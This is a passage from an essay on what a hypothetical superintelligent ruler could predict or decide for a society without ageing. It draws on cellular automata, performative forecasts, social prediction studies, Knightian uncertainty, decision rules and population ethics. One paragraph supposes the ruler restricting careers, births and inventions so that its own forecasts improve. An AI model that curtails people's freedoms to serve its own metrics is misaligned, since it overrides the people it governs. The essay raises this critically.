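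So irreducibility was only a conjecture even for rule 30, Wolfram's favourite example. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that the column never settles on a single colour, but left open whether it eventually repeats some longer pattern. Researchers know more about rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can. A faster processor would help forecasters predict such systems sooner, but *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that adding more processors would not speed up prediction much, because each step has to wait for the one before.

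Wolfram thinks that AI will not get around computational irreducibility. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he describes training a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. The network usually predicted the simple behaviour correctly but got the complicated behaviour only roughly right. He also says that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects of its behaviour that a forecaster can predict with limited effort.

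Those pockets may be all that a ruler needs. Tabatabaei Ghomi considers several ways of making Wolfram's claim precise and finds that each rules out only prediction that meets some maximal standard. A forecaster may be unable to find one method that works in every case, to predict with perfect precision, or to stay ahead of the process indefinitely, but a forecast can be useful without meeting any of these standards. Similarly, a good seating plan for a large wedding is easy to find, even though the best possible one may be practically impossible to compute.

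There is direct evidence that less detailed predictions can succeed where exact ones seem to require computing every step. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld merged neighbouring cells into blocks and gave each block a single colour. They then looked for a new rule that predicted the blocks exactly, meaning that merging the cells and then running the new rule gave the same result as running the original rule and then merging the cells. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 original rules.

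| Rule | Behaviour of single cells | How the cells are merged | What the merged version predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | Seemingly random | In threes, black only if all three are black | How solid black regions shrink |
| 184 | Cars moving along a single lane | In pairs, by the number of cars | Where there are traffic jams |
| 110 | Able to carry out any computation | In fives, so that one pattern stands out from all the others | That this pattern never appears after the start |

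The figure of 240 overstates the result because it counts simplifications that keep almost nothing, such as this version of rule 110. The merged version of rule 184, by contrast, keeps what a driver would want to know. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched blocks of up to seven cells and found 56 more simplifications, many of which also lead to rules that turn every cell the same colour. The 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not simplify, including rule 30, remained unsolved, though Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they only lacked computing power.

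*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) concludes from others' work that a predictive theory may simply depend on finding the right level of description. But a ruler may have to make decisions at a level where society isn't predictable.

Irreducibility would be a serious obstacle to the ruler only if three things were true of its society. The outcome the ruler cares about would have to depend on fine detail that every simpler description loses, an approximate answer would have to be useless, and the ruler would have to be unable to run the calculation faster than the society lives through it. A fast enough computer can stay ahead of an irreducible process by taking the same steps sooner. Nobody has shown that all three conditions hold for any society. They seem unlikely to hold for an outcome like total population, which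 probably depends mostly on average birth and death rates. They are more plausible for a council's decision to end the treatment when one member's change of mind decides the vote.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

People react to predictions about themselves, whereas a forecast doesn't change the weather. Suppose the ruler announces that 90% of people will apply for the ageing treatment in its first month. Some of them expect long queues and decide to wait, so the forecast is wrong.

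A public forecast can still be correct after everyone has heard it and reacted to it. Suppose that when the ruler announces that a share p will apply, the share who actually apply is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. If the ruler announces 90%, then 45% apply, and if the ruler announces 45%, then 67.5% apply. But if the ruler announces 60%, exactly 60% apply.

Even when people react to a published forecast in ways that change the outcome, some forecast will still prove correct under fairly weak conditions. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this in 1954 in *The Predictability of Social Events*, as did Herbert Simon in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*. The forecast and the outcome are both shares between 0 and 1. When the forecast is 0, the outcome cannot be lower, and when the forecast is 1, it cannot be higher. If the outcome changes without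 jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the two must be equal for some forecast, which mathematicians call a fixed point.

To find a forecast that stays accurate once announced, the forecaster has to know how people will react. If reactions are mild, trial and error works. A first forecast of 90% can produce a result of 45%, and announcing each result as the next forecast can then give 67.5%, 56.25% and so on, approaching 60%. If people react more strongly, each correction can overshoot by more than the last. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives general conditions under which repeated correction converges. The proof that an accurate forecast exists also fails if behaviour jumps, for example if nearly everyone stays at home as soon as the forecast passes 50%.

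Another difficulty is that several different forecasts could each come true if announced. If a trusted ruler announces that few people will withdraw their money from a bank, few will, but if the ruler announces that most people will, most will rush to do so. Since either forecast would be accurate, the ruler can't use accuracy to choose between them, yet the choice decides whether the bank survives. The ruler could keep the forecasts secret, but people might still infer them from what the ruler does.

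Future discoveries also limit what can be predicted about a society. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that history depends heavily on what people discover, and that nobody can predict today what they will discover only tomorrow, because they would then already know it. In *After Virtue*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To say what will be invented, they have to describe a wheel, and by doing so they invent it.

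This argument applies to a ruler's own future discoveries. The ruler might forecast how quickly its research will advance, but not the content of a result it has yet to reach. If its discoveries keep changing society, that ignorance also limits its forecasts of society. A ruler that knows more than its subjects may still be able to predict what they will discover, just as a teacher can often predict what a class will work out next.

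Rivals of equal power would be harder still to predict. Suppose two superintelligent systems play a game in which each chooses heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If the first could work out the second's choice, the second could anticipate this and switch. The safest strategy for both is to choose at random, and then neither can predict the other more than half the time. Even a much weaker opponent can do this by flipping a coin, provided the stronger one cannot foresee how it will land. A ruler with no rivals avoids much of this problem, so how predictable a society is depends partly on how many independent powers it contains.

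### Experiments on social prediction

Several large studies have measured how well current methods predict social outcomes. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict how children and their families were doing when the children were 15. The teams had data on 4,242 families from the children's birth to age nine, with 12,942 variables per family. The organizers gave them the true outcomes for half the families and tested their models on others.

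The teams predicted six outcomes, including school grades, eviction and material hardship (such as being unable to pay for food or rent). The organizers scored each model by how much it reduced the squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. A perfect model would score 1, and one that did no better than that baseline would score 0. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. These models were only slightly better than a simple model that used four variables.

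Some of the remaining error may be reducible. A few thousand families is a small sample for learning complicated patterns, and a survey leaves out much of what happens in a family. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. Their paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), concludes that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms. A superintelligence with far richer records would probably do better than the teams, but the study gives no estimate of how much better.

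In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues used a large dataset to try to predict how widely Twitter posts would spread. Their best models, which used information about the content, the person posting and that person's past success, explained less than half of the variance. The team then simulated posts spreading through a similar network. In the simulations, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the network and of each post's appeal could do better, but even small errors in judging appeal considerably reduced the best achievable accuracy.

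An earlier experiment shows more directly why success can be hard to predict. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let about 14,000 people listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose independently. Others were randomly assigned to eight separate groups and could see how often their own group had downloaded each song. The same songs became hits in some groups and not in others, and the outcomes varied more when people could see one another's choices. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. A ruler that knew everyone's taste in music could therefore have ruled out many outcomes, but it would have needed to know much more to predict which song would be most popular.

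### Steering instead of predicting

A ruler powerful enough to control an outcome may not need to predict it. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring the temperature and switching the heating on or off, without forecasting the weather.

The same approach works on some chaotic systems. One is the object described earlier, whose position each second is the square of its previous position, minus 1.9. There is a point near −0.966 metres where the object would stay if placed exactly, but any small deviation from it nearly doubles each second. A controller that can measure the position only to the nearest millimetre or so could not make a useful forecast beyond about ten seconds. But if it waits until the object happens to pass near that point and then corrects the position every second, it can keep the object within about two millimetres of the point indefinitely, with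 nudges of less than a centimetre. Predicting the object's position over 154 seconds, by contrast, required a measurement at the Planck length.

The strongest reply to the limits on forecasting is that the ruler could release the treatment gradually, watch what happens and correct its policy. It could also avoid plans that depend on unpredictable events. Even a small advantage may give it a great deal of control. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than their opponent only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70% of games.

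Steering requires a controller to notice deviations before they become too large to correct. If the controller could check the object only every ten seconds, a one-millimetre error would grow to around 70 centimetres between checks. A policy on births may take decades to show its effects, and some decisions cannot be reversed. People may also resist control, and can do so by acting unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson suggest that if some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, even a superintelligence may find it harder to control people precisely over long periods.

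The ruler could respond to these problems by making society easier to predict. It could assign careers, fix the dates at which people may have children, suppress inventions whose effects it cannot foresee, and prevent rival powers from forming. Its forecasts would improve, partly because its subjects would have fewer ways to act contrary to its predictions. If the ruler judged itself by their accuracy, it would consider this progress.

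A ruler would not always have to restrict people to deal with uncertainty. If it was unsure about future births, it could build spare housing instead of limiting families. It could also keep enough doctors in reserve to deal with whatever side effects appeared. Such measures use resources, but they protect people from surprises without taking away their choices. Better forecasts would not settle how much freedom to give up for safety, because a ruler that knew the consequences of both policies would still have to make that choice.

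## Choosing when no probabilities can be justified

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance that a province will accept limits on births should have evidence that supports a probability close to that. For some events, the evidence may not support any particular probability. A ruler that has to act anyway needs a way to choose without probabilities, and people with the same evidence can defend different methods.

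### Risk and uncertainty

Two books from 1921 introduced the problem. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can express in probabilities, as insurers do with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for the rest, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty. Daniel Ellsberg explains in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that Knight expected to find it where people do not know the relevant frequencies, cannot calculate the probabilities from first principles, face a unique event, or must make an important decision once and for all. The first release of a treatment for ageing could meet all of these conditions.

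In *A Treatise on Probability*, the British economist John Maynard Keynes argued that some probabilities have no numerical value. He also distinguished how strongly evidence favours a conclusion from the amount of evidence, which he called its weight. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses may give it a 50% chance of heads next time. Someone who knows nothing about the coin may also say 50%, but without any evidence for it.

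Knight's idea had political consequences. According to Langlois (2023), in *Frank Knight and the Problem of the Twentieth Century*, reformers such as the philosopher John Dewey hoped that scientific planning would replace an unplanned social order. Knight thought that people in an uncertain world needed judgement, however much science they had. A similar disagreement arises over whether a superintelligence could plan a society.

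### Ellsberg's urn

Knight's distinction would make little practical difference if people always acted as though they had probabilities in mind. Ellsberg proposed a way to test whether they do. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and you choose between bets that pay $100 or nothing.

| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning |
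|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. No probabilities can explain both choices. Someone who prefers I to II must think that red is more likely than black. Someone who prefers IV to III must think that "black or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow", and therefore that black is more likely than red.

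Ellsberg concluded that people were responding to the ambiguity of their information, which depends on how much there is, how reliable it is and how much it conflicts. Many of them kept to their choices after he pointed out the contradiction, including the statistician Leonard Savage, whose own axioms of rational choice rule out this pattern. Knight had wrongly thought that, in a similar case, a man who knew nothing about the proportions of two colours would have to bet as though they were equally likely.

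The pattern may be less common than Ellsberg believed. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve ran their own version of the experiment and found aversion to ambiguity only as a secondary effect (*How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*). Some economists also suspect that people avoid the ambiguous bets because they expect whoever offers them to have rigged the odds, which would be ordinary caution about other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses this explanation. Still, the experiments show only how often people avoid ambiguity, not whether they are right to.

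### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Someone betting on Ellsberg's urn at least knows which colours are possible. Decision theorists call it "unawareness" when the person deciding has not thought of some of the possible outcomes. Richard Ngo, in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, imagines someone two hundred years ago asking whether physics will be the fastest-moving science in 2023. Even if this person listed every science they knew of or could imagine, they would almost certainly leave out computer science.

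Unawareness is harder to handle than an unknown probability. Jaffe points out in *Knightian Uncertainty* that Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence, cannot be applied to an event left out of the model. A forecaster can set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", and Ngo suggests basing this probability on how long the forecaster has studied the subject and how many of their predictions have come true. But it doesn't measure how good or bad the unknown outcome would be, which a ruler also needs to know.

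### One reform, several rules

Suppose that once people live for a thousand years, the ruler considers a reform that limits how long anyone may hold office. The reform has a value of 10 if it succeeds and −20 if it fails, and doing nothing has a value of 0. These values measure everything the ruler cares about, so a loss of 20 is twice as bad as a gain of 10 is good.

The reform succeeds if the older officials accept it or if the younger ones organize to enforce it. The ruler has good evidence that the first has a 0.5 chance of happening and the second a 0.4 chance, but no evidence about how the two are related. If the younger officials would organize only when the older ones accept, the reform has a 0.5 chance of success. If they would organize only when the older ones refuse, it has a 0.9 chance. Assuming that the two events are independent gives 0.7, but the ruler's evidence does not support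 that assumption any more than the others.

One way to represent this state of knowledge is to keep every probability from 0.5 to 0.9 instead of choosing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion. If the chance of success is p, the reform's expected value is

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

This rises from −5 when p is 0.5 to +7 when p is 0.9, crossing zero when p is 2/3. The committee therefore disagrees about whether the reform is better than doing nothing, and the ruler needs a rule to resolve the disagreement.

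| Rule | What the ruler compares | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | The lowest expected values, −5 and 0 | Do nothing |
| Midpoint | The middles of the ranges, +1 and 0 | Reform |
| Permissive | Whether either option is better at every probability in the set | Either |

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the maximin rule a mathematical foundation by proving that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will rank its options by their lowest expected utility over some set of probabilities. The distinctive axiom is uncertainty aversion, which requires an agent that is indifferent between two options to like a mixture of them at least as much as either. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow seem equally good, and both have an unknown chance of winning. Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between them has a chance of exactly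 1/3, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls, so an agent that dislikes ambiguity will value the coin toss as a hedge.

Maximin can mean giving up a large possible gain to avoid a small loss. If an action would gain 1,000 if it succeeded and lose 1 if it failed, but its chance of success might be as low as zero, doing nothing would still be the maximin choice.

The midpoint rule gives equal weight to the worst and best expected values. More generally, a ruler could put a weight w on the worst and the rest on the best, which makes the reform worth 7 − 12w. The ruler goes ahead if w is 50% but does nothing if it is 60%. Its evidence about officials gives it no basis for choosing the weight.

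The permissive rule, which decision theorists call maximality, forbids an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set, as *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains. The rule does not treat the two options as equally good. If they were, adding 1 to the reform's value would make it the better choice, but the rule still allows either option after that addition, because the reform's range is then −4 to +8.

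*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares six rules, including E-admissibility, which allows an option only if it is the best available under at least one probability in the set. Suppose the ruler can also try the reform at half scale, with an extra loss of 1, so that success is worth 4 and failure −11. The trial is better than doing nothing if p is 0.9, and better than the full reform if p is 0.5, so the permissive rule allows it. But E-admissibility forbids it, because at every value of p in the range, either doing nothing or the full reform is better than the trial.

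### Why more computation does not choose the rule

A more powerful ruler could work out what every rule recommends and follow the consequences much further, but it still wouldn't know which rule to use. The rules express different attitudes to ambiguity, so they disagree even when they start from the same probabilities and payoffs. A ruler that chooses maximin over the midpoint gives up possible gains for a better guarantee. How much to give up is a question about values, though it arises from a gap in factual knowledge.

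Some theorists combine the rules. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a choice is objectively rational if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's. Neither option in the example is objectively rational, but doing nothing is subjectively rational. These terms do not remove the problem, because the definition of subjective rationality already includes the attitude of maximin.

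Computation might make the rule unnecessary by narrowing the range to a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute about this. Defenders of precise probabilities think that people fail to have them only because they lack computing power and insight into their own minds. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, for instance, argues that evidence always supports a precise probability, though people with limited minds need not have one. Mark Kaplan replies that when the evidence is thin, even an ideal reasoner who adopts a precise probability claims more than the evidence can justify. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, likewise argues that reflection cannot make up for missing information.

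In the example of the reform, Kaplan and Weirich seem to be right. The two probabilities the ruler knows are consistent with every chance from 0.5 to 0.9, and no further calculation from them can narrow that range. Schoenfield's view is more plausible when the ruler has plenty of evidence but has not yet worked out what it implies.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians hold that a rational agent should have a definite probability for every event and maximize expected utility. If they are right, a superintelligence would need no special attitude to ambiguity, and choosing by maximin would be a mistake.

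The main argument for this view comes from Savage's axioms. One requires that an agent be able to rank any two options, with ties allowed. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires that the choice between two options not depend on cases where both give the same result. In Ellsberg's urn, bets I and II both pay nothing if the ball is yellow, while III and IV both pay $100. If the ball is any other color, III pays the same as I, and IV the same as II. So anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV. Savage proved that an agent who obeys all his axioms acts as though it had a single set of probabilities and maximized expected utility.

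People who reject the conclusion have to reject an axiom. Kaplan rejects the axiom that requires ranking every pair of options, because someone may be undecided between two options without judging them equally good. Ellsberg's subjects reject the sure-thing principle. They can say that the yellow balls matter even though they pay the same in both bets, because adding yellow to a bet on black removes the ambiguity, while adding it to a bet on red creates some.

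The betting argument is meant to show that refusing to use precise probabilities is costly. In a version of an example by the philosopher Adam Elga, someone offers you two bets, one after the other, on one toss of a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a profit of 5. But each bet alone has an expected value between −10 and +15, so a maximin agent that considers them separately refuses both and gives up a certain gain.

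Maximin agents can avoid refusing both bets if they know that both are coming. Once they have taken the first, they will take the second, because it turns a possible loss of 10 into a sure gain of 5. The permissive rule also forbids refusing both bets if the agent applies it to the whole plan, because 5 is better than 0 under every probability. Elga had argued that no rule for sets of probabilities could rule out refusing both bets, but later acknowledged that one could. An agent that does not foresee the second bet may still miss the gain.

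Nate Soares raises another objection to maximin in a series of essays titled *Knightian Uncertainty*. Soares describes two Bayesians who would behave just like a maximin agent. One believes that nature settles every ambiguity in the way that is worst for them. The other believes that all the possible worlds exist and cares only about the one with the worst odds. Soares finds both strange, and takes this as evidence that something is wrong with maximin.

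Soares gives an example in which one of two tennis players would win 99 matches out of 100 against the other, but you don't know which is better. A bookmaker offers you two-to-one odds on the player of your choice. Under maximin, you would refuse the bet, because whichever player you choose might be the weaker one. If the match is already over and you treat the chance that your player won as either 0 or 1, you would refuse the bet even at a billion to one.

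Gilboa and Schmeidler's hedge weakens Soares's objection. If you toss a fair coin to choose the player, you have exactly a 50% chance of winning whoever is better, so a $1 stake at two-to-one odds has an expected profit of 50 cents. But once the coin has chosen a player, the chance of winning again lies somewhere between 1% and 99%, and a maximin agent will want to withdraw. It can take the bet only by committing itself before the toss. This is an uncomfortable feature of maximin, since learning something as harmless as the result of a coin toss can reverse the agent's decision.

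Soares also denies that maximin captures what people mean by caution. In another of his examples, an agent following maximin prefers a gamble that has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 to a drawer that always contains $2 or $10, because the gamble has the higher expected value in the worse of two possible situations. He would express caution by giving bad outcomes a low enough utility. He argues that refusing to bet doesn't avoid the problem, because inaction is a choice too and the agent always has to decide which option is best.

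This last point is correct, but it does not show that the agent must have a precise probability. A ruler that follows maximin and so does nothing has made a definite choice without one. Soares's examples are also mostly objections to maximin. They are weaker against the midpoint rule, which accepts the two-to-one bets on the coin and the tennis match.

The most serious difficulty for the Bayesian reply is that Savage's axioms require a ruler to have probabilities but don't determine which ones. A ruler that assumes the two groups of officials act independently gives the reform a 0.7 chance and an expected value of +1. Another, which suspects that younger officials mostly follow older ones, might give it a 0.6 chance and an expected value of −2. Both rulers satisfy the axioms, and the evidence favours neither. Bayesians can avoid choosing an attitude to ambiguity, but they still have to choose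 a starting probability.

Treating all possibilities as equally likely does not reliably give a justified probability. Suppose a ruler knows only that a political change will take between 1 and 100 years. If every duration is equally likely, there is about a 51% chance that the change takes more than 50 years. But the ruler could also describe the change by its speed, the fraction completed each year. If every speed between 1% and 100% a year is equally likely, the chance is about 1%. Duration and speed describe the same change, and the ruler has no reason to prefer either.

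### Consequences in the distant future

Rulers with long-lived subjects would face this problem whenever they considered the distant future. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that it undermines consequentialism, the view that the rightness of actions depends only on their consequences. His argument, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, is that any action that affects who comes to exist probably has enormous effects that nobody can foresee. A couple who have a child at 200 instead of 30 have a different child, with different descendants. The foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total, so they seem a poor guide to which action is best.

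The usual reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Having a child later might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might having one earlier, and there is no reason to think either more likely. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, argues along these lines that unforeseeable stakes do not change ordinary judgements of expected value. It adds that what matters would still matter even if people could not track it. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that no independent argument justifies treating unforeseeable effects as cancelling, but argues that all practical reasoning would be impossible without this assumption.

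The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts this reply for what she calls simple cases, in which nothing suggests that the hidden effects favour one option. She thinks it fails in complex cases, where there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Ending ageing looks like a complex case. People who expect to live for a thousand years have a personal reason to look after the distant future, but they may also hold on to power and block reforms that later generations need. These considerations are not symmetrical, as the two possible tyrants are, so the ruler cannot assume that they cancel out.

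Some philosophers dispute how to describe the difficulty. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails, which would leave even simple cases unresolved. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying Cluelessness*, explains the problem without using sets of probabilities, so people who reject them may still have to take the problem seriously.

Suppose that releasing the treatment has foreseeable benefits worth 10 more than withholding it, and that the difference in long-run effects has an expected value anywhere between −1,000 and +1,000. The total difference then lies between −990 and +1,010. Doubling the foreseeable advantage to 20 would shift this range only slightly, to between −980 and +1,020, and the permissive rule would allow either choice in both cases.

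Maximin gives a suspicious answer because it selects whichever option the ruler treats as the safe default, with a value of 0. If withholding the treatment counts as 0, the worst expected value of release is −990, so the ruler withholds. If release counts as 0, the worst expected value of withholding is −1,010, so the ruler releases. To avoid this dependence on the default, the ruler would have to estimate the long-run effects of both options separately, and it may have very little evidence about either.

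### What a superintelligence could turn into risk

A superintelligence could remove much of this uncertainty by gathering evidence. It could scan Ellsberg's urn and count the balls. It could try the reform in a few provinces to learn whether the two groups of officials act independently, and if they do, it could justify using 0.7. Evidence can narrow a very wide range of probabilities quickly. Suppose the ruler starts with a range of 1% to 99% for the probability that a hypothesis is true, then observes something a hundred times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The range shrinks to between about 50% and 99.99%.

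The same evidence leaves the range unchanged if the ruler starts with every probability from 0 to 1, an exception the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls belief inertia. Someone who starts at exactly 0 or 1 never changes their probability, and the opinions in between still fill the gap. The ruler therefore has to exclude the most extreme opinions, without evidence, before it can learn anything.

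Computation would help when the ruler already has the evidence but has not worked out what it implies. Soares imagines a friend handing you a complicated logical sentence that is true only if a certain player won the match. A superintelligence might evaluate the sentence and so learn the result. It could also reconcile thousands of studies whose conflicts leave human experts unsure. Not every unpredictable outcome involves Knightian uncertainty, since a chaotic process such as a die roll can have well-supported probabilities even though nobody can predict the result.

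Unawareness would shrink too, since a mind that searched more widely would think of outcomes that people miss. Some unawareness would remain, because the ruler cannot list discoveries it has yet to make. The ruler could use its record of past surprises to estimate how often to expect more, but that record might be a poor guide in an unfamiliar world.

Uncertainty is most likely to remain about events that happen once, far in the future, under conditions with no close precedent. The ruler cannot run ten thousand years of history several times to see how often societies without ageing stagnate. Simulations would help only to the extent that the ruler had evidence they resembled the real society. If people's reactions could make any of several forecasts come true, there may be no probability to find until the ruler decides what to announce.

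For these decisions the ruler would need either an attitude to ambiguity or a starting probability, and its evidence does not supply them. It could ask its subjects how much ambiguity they would accept, as a doctor asks a patient before trying a new drug. But a patient can refuse the drug without stopping anyone else from taking it, whereas the whole society has to live under one policy on births. Cautious and bold citizens could agree on every fact about the policy, including how little anyone knows about its effects, and still want different decisions.

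## Value questions that more computation may not settle

Many moral disputes are easier to resolve. They may arise from factual errors, principles that people apply inconsistently, or cases that nobody has considered. Careful reasoning can expose all of these, and a superintelligence would presumably be very good at it.

An early dispute about votes for women involved all three. In his essay *Government* (1820), the Scottish philosopher James Mill defended representative government but thought that women could go without the vote, because he thought almost all of them shared the interests of their fathers or husbands. The Irish writer William Thompson replied in 1825 with *Appeal of One Half the Human Race*, which he credited partly to his friend Anna Wheeler. Thompson disputed the factual claim that husbands and wives had the same interests. He also noticed that Mill was inconsistent, because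 Mill's case for elections assumed that people with unchecked power over others will abuse it, yet Mill made an exception for husbands. Finally, Thompson asked about the women who had neither a father nor a husband.

Mill and Thompson were both utilitarians, so Thompson could argue from premises that Mill already accepted, including that government should promote everyone's happiness. But a reader who thought women's happiness was unimportant could have granted all of Thompson's points and still opposed giving women the vote.

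A value question that remains open after this kind of scrutiny may have no answer, just as there is probably no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. It may have an answer that nobody can check, like the question of what the last dinosaur ate on its last day. Or it may have an answer that people are too limited to see. Fermat's last theorem, for example, is true but went unproved for more than 350 years.

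Greater intelligence would help most with questions whose answers people are too limited to see. It would help somewhat with questions whose answers nobody can check, because a better reasoner could rule out more wrong answers. It could not supply an answer to a question that has none, though a better reasoner might recognize that the question has no answer.

### Reasoning needs premises

The philosopher David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that moral writers tend to move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Suppose someone argues that the ruler ought to release the ageing treatment because it adds centuries of healthy life. The conclusion follows only with a further premise, such as "the ruler ought to release anything that adds centuries of healthy life". Someone who believes instead that everyone possible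 should get a turn at living can accept the same facts and validly reach the opposite conclusion.

The logician Arthur Prior pointed out a technical exception in 1960. "The treatment works" implies that either the treatment works or everyone ought to die at 80, because an "either … or" statement is true whenever one half is. But the combined statement does not establish what anyone ought to do. To conclude from it that everyone ought to die at 80, a reasoner would first have to learn that the treatment does not work.

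More computation lets a reasoner draw more conclusions from its moral premises and discover where they conflict. But if the premises are consistent and wrong, it will reach many wrong conclusions that are consistent with each other. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who is fairly optimistic about AI, concedes that careful reflection might only make a system's beliefs more coherent.

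Moral rationalists, who think people can know some moral truths by reason alone, have a good reply to Hume. His observation shows that moral conclusions need moral premises, but not that those premises are unknowable. Mathematicians also rely on axioms they do not prove. W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that some duties, such as keeping promises, are self-evident in the way axioms are, though only to a sufficiently mature mind. If he was right, a more capable mind might grasp moral truths that people cannot, much as adults grasp truths that small children cannot.

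Bentham's Bulldog adds that people already know many things they cannot verify, such as that the universe did not appear five minutes ago complete with false memories. That hypothesis is consistent, and no observation could refute it. Evolution did not select people for answering such questions correctly, but it gave them a general ability to reason that also works on philosophy. The process that produces a superintelligence might give it the same ability. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a probability of about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

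The comparison is weaker for ethics than for the age of the universe, because able philosophers find different moral premises self-evident. Even one philosopher can find two conflicting premises self-evident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the Victorian rationalist Henry Sidgwick concluded that duty and self-interest rest on separate basic principles, neither of which reduces to the other. When two reasoners find conflicting premises self-evident, at least one of them is mistaken if there is a fact of the matter, but neither can show the other who is wrong.

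Understanding some premises might also require experience. Bentham's Bulldog considers the worry that an AI unable to feel pain could not see why pain is bad. The AI might learn this from human writing, or its builders might create conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. In either case, the original problem would not have been a lack of computing power.

On Ross's view, people may hold false premises only because they are too limited to see the true ones. But if simple subjectivists are right, two consistent people with different basic premises may have no further question to settle.

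### Principles that cannot all be true

Other moral questions stay open because principles that seem almost undeniable conflict with each other. The clearest examples come from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. A ruler deciding how many births to allow has to make such comparisons.

Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved that no ranking of populations can meet five conditions. In plain words, they are:

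- Egalitarian dominance: If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- Non-elitism: Making one well-off person slightly worse off is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
- Non-extreme priority: Making one person slightly worse off is acceptable if it turns enough lives that are barely worth living into excellent ones.
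- Weak non-sadism: There is some number of bad lives, meaning lives worse than a neutral one, such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding them.
- Weak quality addition: There is some number of terrible lives such that adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding those terrible lives along with any number of lives barely worth living.

Here "acceptable" means the result is at least as good as before. The last condition follows Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, which states it slightly more strongly than Arrhenius does because the proof depends on the stronger version.

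A short version of the argument uses five populations. Suppose that lives barely worth living come in three grades, with grade 3 the best. The numbers are illustrative, because the conditions imply that suitable numbers exist but don't specify them.

| Population | Excellent lives | Lives barely worth living | Bad or terrible lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1,002,000 at grade 2 | None |
| B | 2,000 | 1,000,000 at grade 1 | None |
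| C | 2,000 | None | 10 bad |
| D | 1,000 | 1,000,980 at grade 3 | 10 bad, 10 terrible |
| E | None | 1,002,000 at grade 3 | None |

A is at least as good as B by repeated use of non-elitism, because A has 2,000 fewer excellent lives but a million people at grade 2 instead of grade 1. B is at least as good as C by weak non-sadism, because B has a million lives worth living in place of C's ten bad ones. C is at least as good as D by weak quality addition, because D has ten terrible lives and a great many mediocre ones in place of C's thousand excellent lives.

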